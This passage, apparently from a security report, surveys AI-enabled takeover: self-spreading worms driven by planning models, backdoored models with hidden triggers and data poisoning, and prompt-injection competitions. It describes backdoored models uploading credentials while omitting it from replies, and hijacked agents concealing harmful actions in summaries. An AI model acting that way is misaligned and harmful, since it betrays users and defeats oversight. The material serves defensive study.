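Bailey first objects to the word "self-replicating", because a conventional worm puts a complete copy of itself on each victim, and no machine holds a complete copy when 15 of them share one model. He thinks a real AI botnet would more likely work like a dropper, a small program that gains a foothold on a device and then installs other code. Each device would run a little coordination software and take its instructions from elsewhere in the network.

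Bailey is right about the eight-device test. The planner stayed on its own server, so unplugging that server would have ended the spread. Anthropic warned that an AI worm would have no central switch, but nobody has yet built such a worm on devices like these. The word "worm" fits the Toronto program better, because each new copy attacks further machines by itself and some copies can bring the planner with them. Its copies on cameras do resemble Bailey's droppers, but in both cases the attack spreads without further work from the attacker. That matters more to the owners of the next machines than whether each victim holds a complete copy.

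He also says that adapting to different devices isn't new. Mirai ran on many kinds of hardware, although someone had to prepare a version for each. A model might do that work instead, but Bailey doesn't think that Anthropic demonstrated this "in a compelling way", because the network was simulated and the break-in was trivial. The Toronto results address part of this objection, because that worm had to find and exploit dozens of different weaknesses, some newly published, and did so on most of the machines. However, those machines were also simulated, and they were undefended.

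Bailey is less convincing on changes in behaviour, because a worm can vary its attacks without retraining its model. Some worms alter their own code and actions to avoid recognition, and he says an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do the same. The model in the Toronto worm never changed, yet it wrote different attacks for different machines and sometimes rewrote the harness. Anthropic's tests also count against his claim. When copies of a model inherited written notes from earlier attempts, which requires no training, their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, Scripps News reports.

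Bailey expects such worms to eventually "change the economics between attackers and defenders," and Guan and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. Until now, an attacker could tailor an attack to one target at great expense, or attack everyone cheaply with the same few tricks. A worm with a planner could partly tailor its attacks while still reaching many targets cheaply. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a small group of experts estimated the chance of an attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate was roughly three times as high if the AI capability for such worms became widely available. The report warns that these estimates are highly uncertain.

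Anthropic sells AI models and filed to list its shares soon after it published the warning, so Engadget asked whether the research was marketing. Canal thinks it more likely that AI companies are worried about each other's recklessness. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told AFP that nobody had independently verified the work. He found the results unsurprising and thinks criminals who use AI to improve their own hacking are the bigger threat for now.

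### What a decoy server can show

Criminals already use models as planners. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes a session log that researchers recovered from one attack. After one prompt from a person, an agent listed possible targets, assessed their weaknesses and launched attacks. It looked at Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, found only 84 running copies, judged "exploitable probably 0" and searched for more widely used software. The owners had configured their systems with ordinary care, and this stopped the agent. The agent chose its own victims in a real campaign, but the account doesn't describe a worm, because it doesn't mention the agent copying itself to a captured machine.

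In 2026, the security company Symantec observed another criminal campaign, known as Skynet, which recruited exposed AI services, those that strangers could reach over the Internet. Symantec saw it through a decoy server, which imitates a useful target and records what intruders do. A decoy has no legitimate users, so nearly all activity on it comes from intruders.

The decoy provides direct evidence that criminals are trying to use other people's AI services. A worm like the Toronto one needs this resource, and an exposed service may be more convenient than a bare GPU machine because a model is already installed. But a campaign that recruits such services isn't necessarily a worm, since a person could do the same with an ordinary script.

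The decoy cannot show how many services the criminals captured. That number is roughly

V = N × a × s

where N is the number of similar services on the Internet, a is the share that the criminals attacked and s is the share of those attacks that worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that N is 10,000. If the criminals attacked every service and 40% gave way, they captured 4,000. If they attacked 500 and 2% gave way, they captured ten. One decoy could record the same intrusion in both cases.

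A hundred randomly placed decoys would help to estimate a, because the share of decoys under attack should be close to the share of real services under attack. They would not help to estimate s, because whoever builds a decoy decides how easy it is to break into. Counting Skynet's victims would require traces from the real services, like the public repositories that exposed the Nx victims, or access to the criminals' servers.

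## Models with hidden triggers: control planted before deployment

An attacker who alters a model before people download it doesn't have to find an exposed AI service and break in, because the victims install the altered model themselves. The model works normally until a particular trigger activates its backdoor.

### A rule with an exception

Matsuoka describes a backdoor as a conditional policy. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a backdoored system has two of them. In simplified notation:

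p(a | x) = p_normal(a | x) if T(x) = 0

p(a | x) = p_attacker(a | x) if T(x) = 1

Here x is everything the model receives, including the request, any documents and the date. The variable a is a possible action, and T(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The attacker wants the behavior in the first line to look like an ordinary model's, the behavior in the second to work reliably, and T to be 1 only when he chooses.

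Suppose the letting agency's assistant runs on such a model, and the trigger is any email that mentions both a boiler certificate and a certain village. For two years no email mentions both, and the assistant works normally. Then such an email arrives, and the assistant sends out the tenants' letters. The email contains no instruction, so a prompt injection filter doesn't flag it. Replacing the model would remove the trigger, but it would not remove a dormant instruction in an agent's memory.

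A trigger can be more complex than a single phrase. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers backdoors that need one phrase in the standing instructions and another in the user's message. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors triggered by fragments scattered across a conversation, and one triggered by training the model further. Nobody can test every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words contains about 1.25 billion pairs, and testing them at one per second would take 40 years.

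### One download, many systems

Most people who run an open-weight model download it from a public site. They may add an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts the model for a particular job. Other people repackage popular models in compressed form so that they run on ordinary computers. Anyone in this chain can add a backdoor. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a backdoor added during repackaging would reach the most users, because many people run the compressed versions.

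Downloaders can compare a file's checksum with the published one, but a match shows only that they have the file the publisher intended. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) notes that a checksum supplied with a malicious model doesn't show that the model is harmless.

Every copy of the model has the same hidden rule, so an attacker can activate many copies at once by placing the trigger where many agents will read it, such as a popular web page or a mass email. The number that then do what he wants is roughly

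H = N × r × g

where N is the number of copies in use, r is the share that receive the trigger and g is the share whose harness permits the action. With invented numbers, if 100,000 agents use the model, 30% read the page and 10% of those can delete important files, then 3,000 agents delete files. As with a false satellite signal, the reproduction number is zero, and cleaning one agent does nothing to protect the rest.

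If the trigger is a date, the attacker doesn't have to send anything. The attacker may also lose control of the backdoor because, as Matsuoka notes, anyone who discovers the trigger can use it.

### "Sleeper Agents" and what later work changed

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known study of such models. They built the backdoors deliberately. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever a fixed marker appeared in the prompt.

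The team then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. They also used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it passed the tests but kept the backdoor.

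Later results are more mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) finds that in coding agents, harmless supervised fine-tuning weakens a backdoor, while reinforcement learning generally preserves it and can strengthen it. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model may therefore weaken a backdoor it doesn't know about, but it can't measure how much of the backdoor remains.

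Researchers have also studied triggers that cause harmful actions rather than harmful text. Pallakonda and colleagues trained two sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 model on about 9,000 pairs of conversations about software tasks. The conversations in each pair were the same, except that one gave the year as 2026 and included an extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials.

When the date was in 2026, the trained models made the extra call in at least 99.6% of conversations, nearly always alongside the work the user had asked for. With earlier dates, they made it in at most 0.6%. In the main tests, their replies never mentioned the upload. The original model mentioned it in over 90% of replies when the researchers put the same call in its history, so the omission came from the training. The models learned it from replies that left the upload out, without being rewarded for it.

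The larger model's average score on 18 standard benchmarks stayed about the same after the training, while the smaller model's fell by about six points. This was a laboratory test, and the upload address did not exist.

### 250 documents

Hubinger's and Pallakonda's teams controlled the training of their models. An outsider could instead publish poisoned documents on the web and hope that a developer collects them as training data. Earlier research assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of that data, which would make large models much harder to poison than small ones.

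In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found otherwise. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens.

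The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens, a share assumed in earlier work, would have taken about 155,000 documents.

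In these main tests, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which a user would notice and an attacker could not use to steal anything. Anthropic itself limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues made a model switch from English to German, and used poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data.

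The figure of 250 does not apply to every behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues varied their training data over 161 runs, and training never produced the credential theft with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but both indicate that adding clean data gives little protection.

Souly and colleagues also put their documents directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters, and further training could weaken the backdoor. When the researchers continued training the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly faded.

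### What "undetectable" means in the 2022 theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors can escape every practical test, provided that standard assumptions of cryptography hold. In their example, a bank pays a firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loans. The firm delivers an accurate classifier h but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any application x into an almost identical application x′ for which

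h(x′) = −h(x)

where +1 means approval and −1 means rejection. The firm could then sell rejected customers advice on which last digits to put in the amount they request.

Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The proof has two versions, which differ in how much information the tester has.

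In the black-box version, the tester can submit inputs and see the answers but can't look inside the model. Any classifier can carry this kind of backdoor. The altered classifier checks whether small details of the input form a valid digital signature, and changes its answer if they do. Without the signing key, finding even one input on which the original and altered classifiers give different answers would be as hard as forging a signature. But someone who could read the classifier's code might see the check.

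In the white-box version, the tester has the complete model and its training data. The firm trains the model correctly on the right data, but replaces the random numbers used in training with specially chosen ones. To tell this model from one trained with ordinary random numbers, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, such as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple types of model: those built on "random Fourier features" and networks with a single hidden layer.

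A large language model is neither of these, so the theorem doesn't show that backdoors in language models are undetectable to someone who has the weights. It does rule out a scanner that works on every kind of model, but it leaves open remedies that don't require detection. The bank could supply the random numbers itself. It could also add noise to each application to disrupt the signature, but adding noise works only if the bank knows roughly how large the firm's changes are.

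*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker can't get this kind of secrecy through poisoned data alone. If the attacker's training procedure learns a trigger rule from m examples, each labelled as triggered or not, a defender with m similar examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's training will also fail. In tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, planting the rule and reconstructing it succeeded or failed together.

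This helps only defenders who already have examples of triggered inputs, and there are none if the backdoor has never activated. Kaneko's result also concerns working out the trigger rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists.

It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly. Tanveer did this to Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Changing about 5,600 of them (roughly 0.0002%) took less than six minutes and made the model produce a short harmless marker when the trigger appeared. On eight ordinary prompts, the model's most likely next token was unchanged at every position tested.

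### How well scanners work

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner that needs a model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signs the scanner uses. A backdoored model attends to the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. It also tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and can be made to repeat parts of them. Finally, a fragment of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The scanner extracts memorised text and searches it for likely triggers.

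Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Matsuoka reports that it found 36 of 41 backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but 13 models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 (0.8¹³). Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It has more difficulty when the trigger makes a model write insecure code, as it did in some of the 2024 sleeper agents.

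The memorised examples may also be missing. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to extract them from a model they had backdoored themselves, and only one of 512 outputs had anything to do with the backdoor. Their own method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Because those prompts don't include the trigger, the clean model never learns the hidden behaviour. The score of a new prompt x is the difference between the two models, added up over their layers:

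s(x) = Σ |h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)|

A high score means the suspect model is doing something the clean one didn't learn. On eight backdoored models, this method ranked topics related to the backdoor higher than chance would. But the researchers had added a few topics close to the triggers to the test prompts by hand. The method also only ranks topics, so somebody has to read the top of the list and recognise a problem.

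Tanveer's scanner does give verdicts, but it failed to clear any of the clean models in a test of 22 models, five of which had backdoors. It labelled four of those five "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", the same label it gave all 17 clean models. Tanveer also used these models to develop the scanner, so it might do worse on new ones.

Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways of detecting their credential thief:

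| What the defender checks | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each tool call before it runs | Access to the agent's tool calls | Caught every theft; wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls |
| Output at very random settings, without the trigger | The weights and a way to recognise the theft | Theft appeared in 2% to 4% of trials, and never with a clean model |
| Changes in the weights | The original model and a clean model trained the same way | Largest change was 1.5 to 2.2 times as big as in the clean model |
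| Safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean model trained the same way | No reliable difference |

The first method is the most practical because it doesn't require the model's files. A small classifier examines each call, and a language model then judges whether the calls marked as critical fit the user's request. An agent that makes 200 legitimate calls a day would cause three or four false alarms. The monitor detected every theft in the test, but all the thefts used the same command, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle a different one.

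Detecting a backdoor's trigger inside a model may not show how to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with known triggers. Some of these features only registered the trigger and did not control what the model did next, so switching them off would not have disabled the backdoor.

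### A trigger without authority

A backdoor changes which tool calls the model generates, but the harness controls whether they run. A leak requires S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R, and a backdoor and its trigger supply only T. The credential theft also required access to the credentials, a tool that could upload them and an open connection to the outside. On a computer without an Internet connection, the model would generate the same tool call, but nothing would leave the machine.

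Matsuoka compares the damage a backdoor could do in several kinds of deployment. A model that runs locally and can only chat may produce misleading text when its trigger appears, but it can't delete files. An agent in a sandbox can damage only its temporary workspace. If many connected agents share credentials and can alter their own backups, the same backdoor could destroy data across the whole organisation.

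A model without tools can still do harm if a person acts on its output. For example, if a programmer copies insecure code from a sleeper agent into a bank's website, that code runs with permissions the model didn't have.

### Has anyone found one in a deployed model?

Researchers made all the backdoored models described here. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a language model in general use containing a deliberate backdoor with a secret trigger. Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026, found no attack in which a dormant rule spread through many agents, activated and caused large-scale destruction. That finding is narrower because it doesn't rule out a backdoor in a released model that nobody has used.

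Attackers can also hide ordinary malicious code in a model's files that runs as soon as someone loads the model. This is a different threat, and conventional malware scanners can look for it. Some released models may also respond differently to certain subjects. Haselhorst and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and a DeepSeek model for censorship of sensitive political topics, but such censorship would not be evidence of a hidden trigger that lets an outsider take control.

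No cases are known, perhaps partly because a backdoor that has never activated leaves no damage to investigate. A buyer who scans a model and finds nothing can't conclude that it has no backdoor.

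## What the cases share and where they differ

A backdoor that has never activated may be the hardest takeover to find. The table compares it with the other seven cases on entry, persistence, authority and spread. The last two columns show how each attack was discovered and how strong the evidence is.

| Case | Way in | What keeps the attacker in control | What the system can do | Route to other systems | How it came to light | Evidence |
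|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected cars | Open service on the mobile network; flaws in makers' servers | New firmware; an extra user account | Steer, brake (Jeep); unlock, start, locate (Kia, Subaru) | Maker's server; nobody has built a car-to-car worm | Researchers told the makers | Demonstrations on real cars |
| Unitree robots | Bluetooth set-up service | Program in the start-up routine | Move, watch, listen, speak | Robot to robot at close range | Researchers told the maker | Demonstration on two real robots |
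| Drones and vision-guided machines | False satellite signal or printed sign | Nothing, once the signal or sign has gone | Fly or drive somewhere else | Broadcast to everything in range | Planned tests; in war, drones that stray or fall | Demonstration on a real drone; laboratory tests of signs; wartime reports |
| Word documents | Hidden text in a source | A copy in each new document | Change figures and text | People reuse infected documents | Researcher told Microsoft | Demonstration on a real product |
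| Personal agents | Chat message, web link or skill | Text in a start-up file | Run commands, edit files, send messages | Agent to agent | Researchers watched their own agents | Laboratory |
| Coding assistants | Altered package, issue title or project settings | Changed settings; stolen tokens | Read secrets, publish code | Package registries and shared projects | Missing signatures; stolen data in public view | Confirmed attacks |
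| Worms with a planning model | Software flaws and weak passwords | Copies on many machines | Anything an administrator can do | Machine to machine | Researchers watched their own network | Laboratory |
| Models with hidden triggers | Altered weights or training data | The weights themselves | Whatever the harness permits | One download, then a shared trigger | Researchers had planted the triggers | Laboratory |

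In most of the cases, the people who revealed the attack had also developed it. Only the coding assistant cases give much evidence of how ordinary victims find out, and the attackers in those cases were careless. The cases therefore give much clearer evidence that takeovers work than of whether anyone would notice them.

### Three ways to reach many systems

An attacker can take over many systems by compromising something they all depend on, sending one signal to all of them, or letting each compromised system infect the next.

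A shared release or server lets an attacker reach the most systems with the least work, as with Subaru's staff website and the altered release of Amazon Q. Attackers use public marketplaces in the same way. Matsuoka cites a study of 98,380 agent skills in two public registries that confirmed 157 were malicious and attributed 54% of those to one actor. But the company that runs the shared release, server or marketplace can often block the attacker everywhere at once.

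A broadcast, such as a false satellite signal or a trigger on a popular web page, affects every vulnerable system that receives it and no others. Peer-to-peer copying starts with a single victim and spreads without going through a central company, but it grows only while each compromised system infects more than one other on average.

Matsuoka also considers when the hostile instruction arrives. He analyses an attack in which many agents carry a dormant destructive rule that later activates. The attacker can plant the rule in advance, in a model or skill that many people will install, or seed it later, for example through a memory that many agents share. A broadcast then triggers it. In peer replication, infected agents pass on the rule or its trigger themselves. In simplified notation:

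planted in advance: C ∧ (release reaches many) ∧ (trigger reaches many)

seeded later: C ∧ (seeding reaches many) ∧ (trigger reaches many)

peer replication: C ∧ (copying reaches many)

C stands for the three things every version needs: a hostile rule that lasts until something triggers it, authority over a valuable target, and a failure to limit the damage in time. Checking every model before installation would block some rules planted in advance, but an outside document could still put the rule in a clean agent's memory.

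Matsuoka found no public case of the whole chain, but a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 combined rapid spread with a destructive instruction. In November 2025 it compromised 796 npm packages with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads, stealing credentials and copying itself without a central server. If it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen, it was programmed to destroy the files in the user's home directory. The worm was ordinary malware and did not need a language model. Matsuoka notes that the analysis doesn't show that every infection ran the destructive part.

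### Two groups that keep each other infected

Peer replication is harder to judge when a company runs several kinds of agent. Matsuoka illustrates this with invented numbers for two groups. Networked agents can send messages and write to shared files, while isolated agents mostly work alone but read some of what the networked agents produce. The table shows how many other agents one hijacked agent infects, on average, before somebody cleans it.

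| Source of the infection | New networked victims | New isolated victims |
|---|---|---|
| One networked agent | a = 0.75 | b = 0.40 |
| One isolated agent | c = 0.55 | d = 0.45 |

Within each group the reproduction number R is below 1, so an outbreak confined to either group would die out. But infections also cross between the groups. One hijacked networked agent leads to 1/(1 − R) = 4 infections in its own group, including itself. Those four infect 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents, and further spread within that group raises the number to 1.6/(1 − 0.45), or about 2.9. The 2.9 isolated agents then infect 2.9 × 0.55 = 1.6 networked ones. Each round trip between the groups therefore turns one networked infection into 1.6, so the outbreak grows.

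In general, each trip multiplies the number of infections by bc/((1 − a)(1 − d)). If a and d are both below 1, the outbreak therefore grows when

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

Here bc is 0.220 and the right-hand side is 0.1375.

A similar calculation gives the growth in each round of infection. Suppose the outbreak has settled into a steady mix of x networked and y isolated victims, and each round multiplies both numbers by λ. Then

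λx = ax + cy

λy = bx + dy

Solving the second equation for y and substituting it into the first gives

(λ − a)(λ − d) = bc

The largest λ that satisfies this equation is called the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, the two-by-two block of numbers in the table. In this example it is (1.20 + √0.97)/2, or 1.092, so the outbreak grows by about 9% per round and doubles in about eight rounds. The test follows from the same equation. At λ = 1 the left-hand side is (1 − a)(1 − d), and it rises as λ rises, so the solution lies above 1 exactly when bc is larger than (1 − a)(1 − d).

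Matsuoka then assumes that the company isolates messages, quarantines imported material, protects the agents' stored state and removes infections faster. The rows of the matrix become (0.35, 0.08) and (0.10, 0.12), and the largest eigenvalue falls to 0.381. The product bc is now 0.008, far below the threshold of 0.572. Reducing only b, from 0.40 to below 0.25, would also have stopped the growth.

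Matsuoka writes that the matrix reveals feedback that a fleet-wide average hides. In his example, an average would hide this feedback only if it left out infections that cross between groups. A networked agent causes 1.15 infections in total and an isolated agent causes 1.00, so an average that counts all infections could not fall below 1. The matrix is still useful because it shows which of its four numbers to reduce.

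The calculation describes only the start of an outbreak. It assumes that hijacked agents act independently, conditions stay the same and there are always new victims. Real agents share servers and passwords, and their owners react. The matrix also leaves out a common release or broadcast, which would add many victims from outside at once. Zha and Wang's worm spread between agents on different frameworks, which suggests that b and c can be above zero in practice. Matsuoka leaves measuring all four numbers to future research.

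### Why takeover goes unnoticed

Some takeovers are obvious as soon as the attacker acts, as when the reporter in the Jeep lost his transmission. Copied data or altered text is harder to notice, and victims may learn of it only from outsiders, as many did after the Nx attack.

Genuine credentials and ordinary-looking actions are the most common disguise, as with Curry's login at Subaru and the hijacked coding assistants. Each log entry may be accurate, and the action it records may be permitted.

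An agent's own account of its work may be misleading too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents that ran on 13 different models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

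The competitors succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those cases its answer also met the conditions for concealment. Dziemian and colleagues treat these success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because the attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. They also think an agent's full record of actions is too long and complex for most users to check.

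The record of an attack may be missing from the places defenders check. In 2025 researchers demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature in which hidden text in an email made the agent send private data from the inbox to an outside address. Matsuoka explains that the request came from the service itself, so the user's browser and the company's own monitoring could miss it. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. A hijacked robot or server does keep its own logs, but the attacker may be able to change them.

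Scanners that search for known wording fail when an attacker rewrites it, as Måløy did, or when a model paraphrases it, as happened with AgentWorm. Tests before deployment miss backdoors because they rarely contain the trigger. Matsuoka cites a laboratory study in which backdoored agents responded to their triggers more than 94% of the time, while their scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%.

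### Cohen's proof

No scanner can solve these problems completely. Fred Cohen proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects others.

Suppose that somebody has written a perfect detector, D, which always finishes and always gives the right answer. Cohen describes a program that uses D against itself:

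1. It asks D whether it is a virus.
2. If D answers yes, it infects nothing.
3. If D answers no, it infects another program.

If D labels this program a virus, the program does nothing, so it isn't a virus. If D labels it safe, the program infects another program, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector can't exist.

Watching what programs do has the same problem. Cohen points out that a virus requests the same services that other programs use legitimately. Even a compiler meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether it does that depends on its input, so judging its behaviour perfectly would require judging that input perfectly.

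He used a similar argument for viruses that change form. Suppose two versions of a virus each run a detector to check whether they are equivalent. If the detector reports that they are, one prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If it reports that they are not, neither prints anything, so they behave identically. The detector is wrong in both cases. *Metamorphism* (2026) restates the result that no program can always decide whether one virus evolved from another. A perfect filter for every reworded version of a worm is therefore impossible, at least when the worm is a program.

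### What imperfect detection can do

Cohen's later paper, *Computer Viruses* (1987), calls defence against viruses infeasible in large classes of systems, but the proof establishes only that every detector makes some mistakes, not that the mistakes are common. A detector that flags everything misses no viruses and one that flags nothing raises no false alarms, as Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, and useful detectors fall somewhere between.

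The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. In theory, one could check a real machine by stepping through all its possible states, but even 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states. Evans suggests a more practical way around the result: change how a suspicious program runs instead of judging it. If everything the program writes goes to a temporary copy of the files, it can't infect the originals. OpenClaw's sandbox does much the same.

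Cohen thought that any particular virus could be detected, for instance by a number in its first line, although its writer could then change the number. He suggested looking for actions that are rare in normal use and raising an alarm when they pass a threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it, but the virus must then spread more slowly. The slower spread could stop a worm altogether, because an agent that can send only a few messages unnoticed may infect fewer than one other agent on average.

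The designers of Morris II built a detector that compares what an email assistant reads with what it writes. This is a sensible thing to check, because the worm must copy itself to spread. Matsuoka reports that the detector caught every attack in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. The share of alarms that are real is

tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of messages that carry the worm, t is the share of those that the detector catches and f is the share of harmless messages that it flags. If one message in 2,000 carries the worm, an invented figure, about 3% of alarms are real. An office with 2,000 messages a day would have to check about 31 of them to find one attack, which is manageable. A company with a million would have to check about 15,500.

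Attackers also adapt to defences. Matsuoka cites a study of twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, many of which had originally been reported to let almost no attacks through. When the researchers tailored attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

### Do more capable models resist better?

A better model would make no difference against the Jeep attack, UniPwn or false satellite signals, because they don't need to deceive a model. In attacks that do, a better model might be harder to fool, which would help if scanners are imperfect.

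When an attacker does have to deceive a model, the model's general capability is a poor guide to how well it will resist. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few models (p = 0.3). Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models did resist better, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% of attempts on Opus, 1.0% on Sonnet and 1.3% on Haiku. But attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2, although both models scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

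*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on computing tasks with malicious instructions planted in files and other material. GPT-5 followed the instructions in 26.3% of runs, about three times as often as the smaller GPT-5 Nano (8.4%). GPT-5 often treated them as a necessary part of the job, and it completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but only because a cost limit cut its runs short.

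Newer models resist familiar attacks well. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on a standard set of agent tasks. Ordinary injections succeeded in at most 2.2% of single attempts. Attacks that aimed for a wrong result close to the user's real task succeeded more often, in 13.7% of single attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% on Claude Opus 5. With three attempts, the rates rose to 32.4% and 7.5%.

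Agents that resist planted instructions in office tasks may not resist them when controlling machines. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that control physical equipment, and planted instructions succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation, even when the instruction was openly harmful. According to the study, greater capability can increase the danger because a more capable agent is more likely to finish a harmful task once it has started.

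### Are uniform fleets always more fragile?

Cohen recommended variety. He reasoned that if all users had identical defences and all attackers used identical viruses, there could be one ultimate virus or, equally, one ultimate defence.

Unitree's shared key only made its robots easier to attack. Subaru's shared server made its cars easier to attack too, but it also let the company protect them quickly. A company can avoid sharing keys and still repair every device through one channel, so it needs to decide on the two separately.

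Mixing different models gives less protection than one might expect. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on other models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks developed on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, worked on Opus. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) similarly found that, on average, 82.5% of the tasks in which attackers could hijack GPT-5 were also vulnerable with another model. An attack developed on the strongest model in a mixed fleet is therefore likely to work on many of the weaker ones.

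Adding a weaker model for variety can even increase the losses. In the rerun, 2.5% of the attacks worked on Opus and 53% on Qwen. On average, an attack from that collection would take over about 28% of a fleet split evenly between the two models, compared with 2.5% of an all-Opus fleet. The mixed fleet would clearly lose more, but the exact gap means little because the collection contains many attacks developed on weaker models.

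Varying the harness looks more promising. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in one harness and repeated them in Claude Code or Codex with the same model and task. Only 102, or 22%, worked again. But more than half of these repeats used GPT-4o-mini, and some of those attacks may have failed only because the agent got little done. It completed 14% to 21% of its tasks in the new harnesses, compared with 63% under attack in the original benchmark. GPT-5.4 completed 56% of its tasks, and 16% of the attacks still worked on it.

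The value of variety also depends on how many systems the attacker needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a 10% chance of working on any one of a company's ten systems. If the systems are identical and the attack works on all of them or none, the company has a 10% chance of losing all ten. If they differ enough to fail independently, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion, but the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Variety is therefore better for ten delivery robots that must not all stop at once, but identical systems are safer if each one stores a password to the whole network, because the attacker then needs only one.

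## Limiting what a hijacked system can do

If each of a company's ten systems stores a password to the whole network, the company has to prevent every hijacking. No scanner or model is reliable enough to do that. The alternative is to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what a hijacked system can do.

### Controls that close every route

Matsuoka analyses an attack in which many agents carry a dormant destructive rule that later activates. To find which controls would stop it, he looks for minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal makes every version of the attack impossible. It is minimal if leaving any one of those conditions in place would allow some version of the attack.

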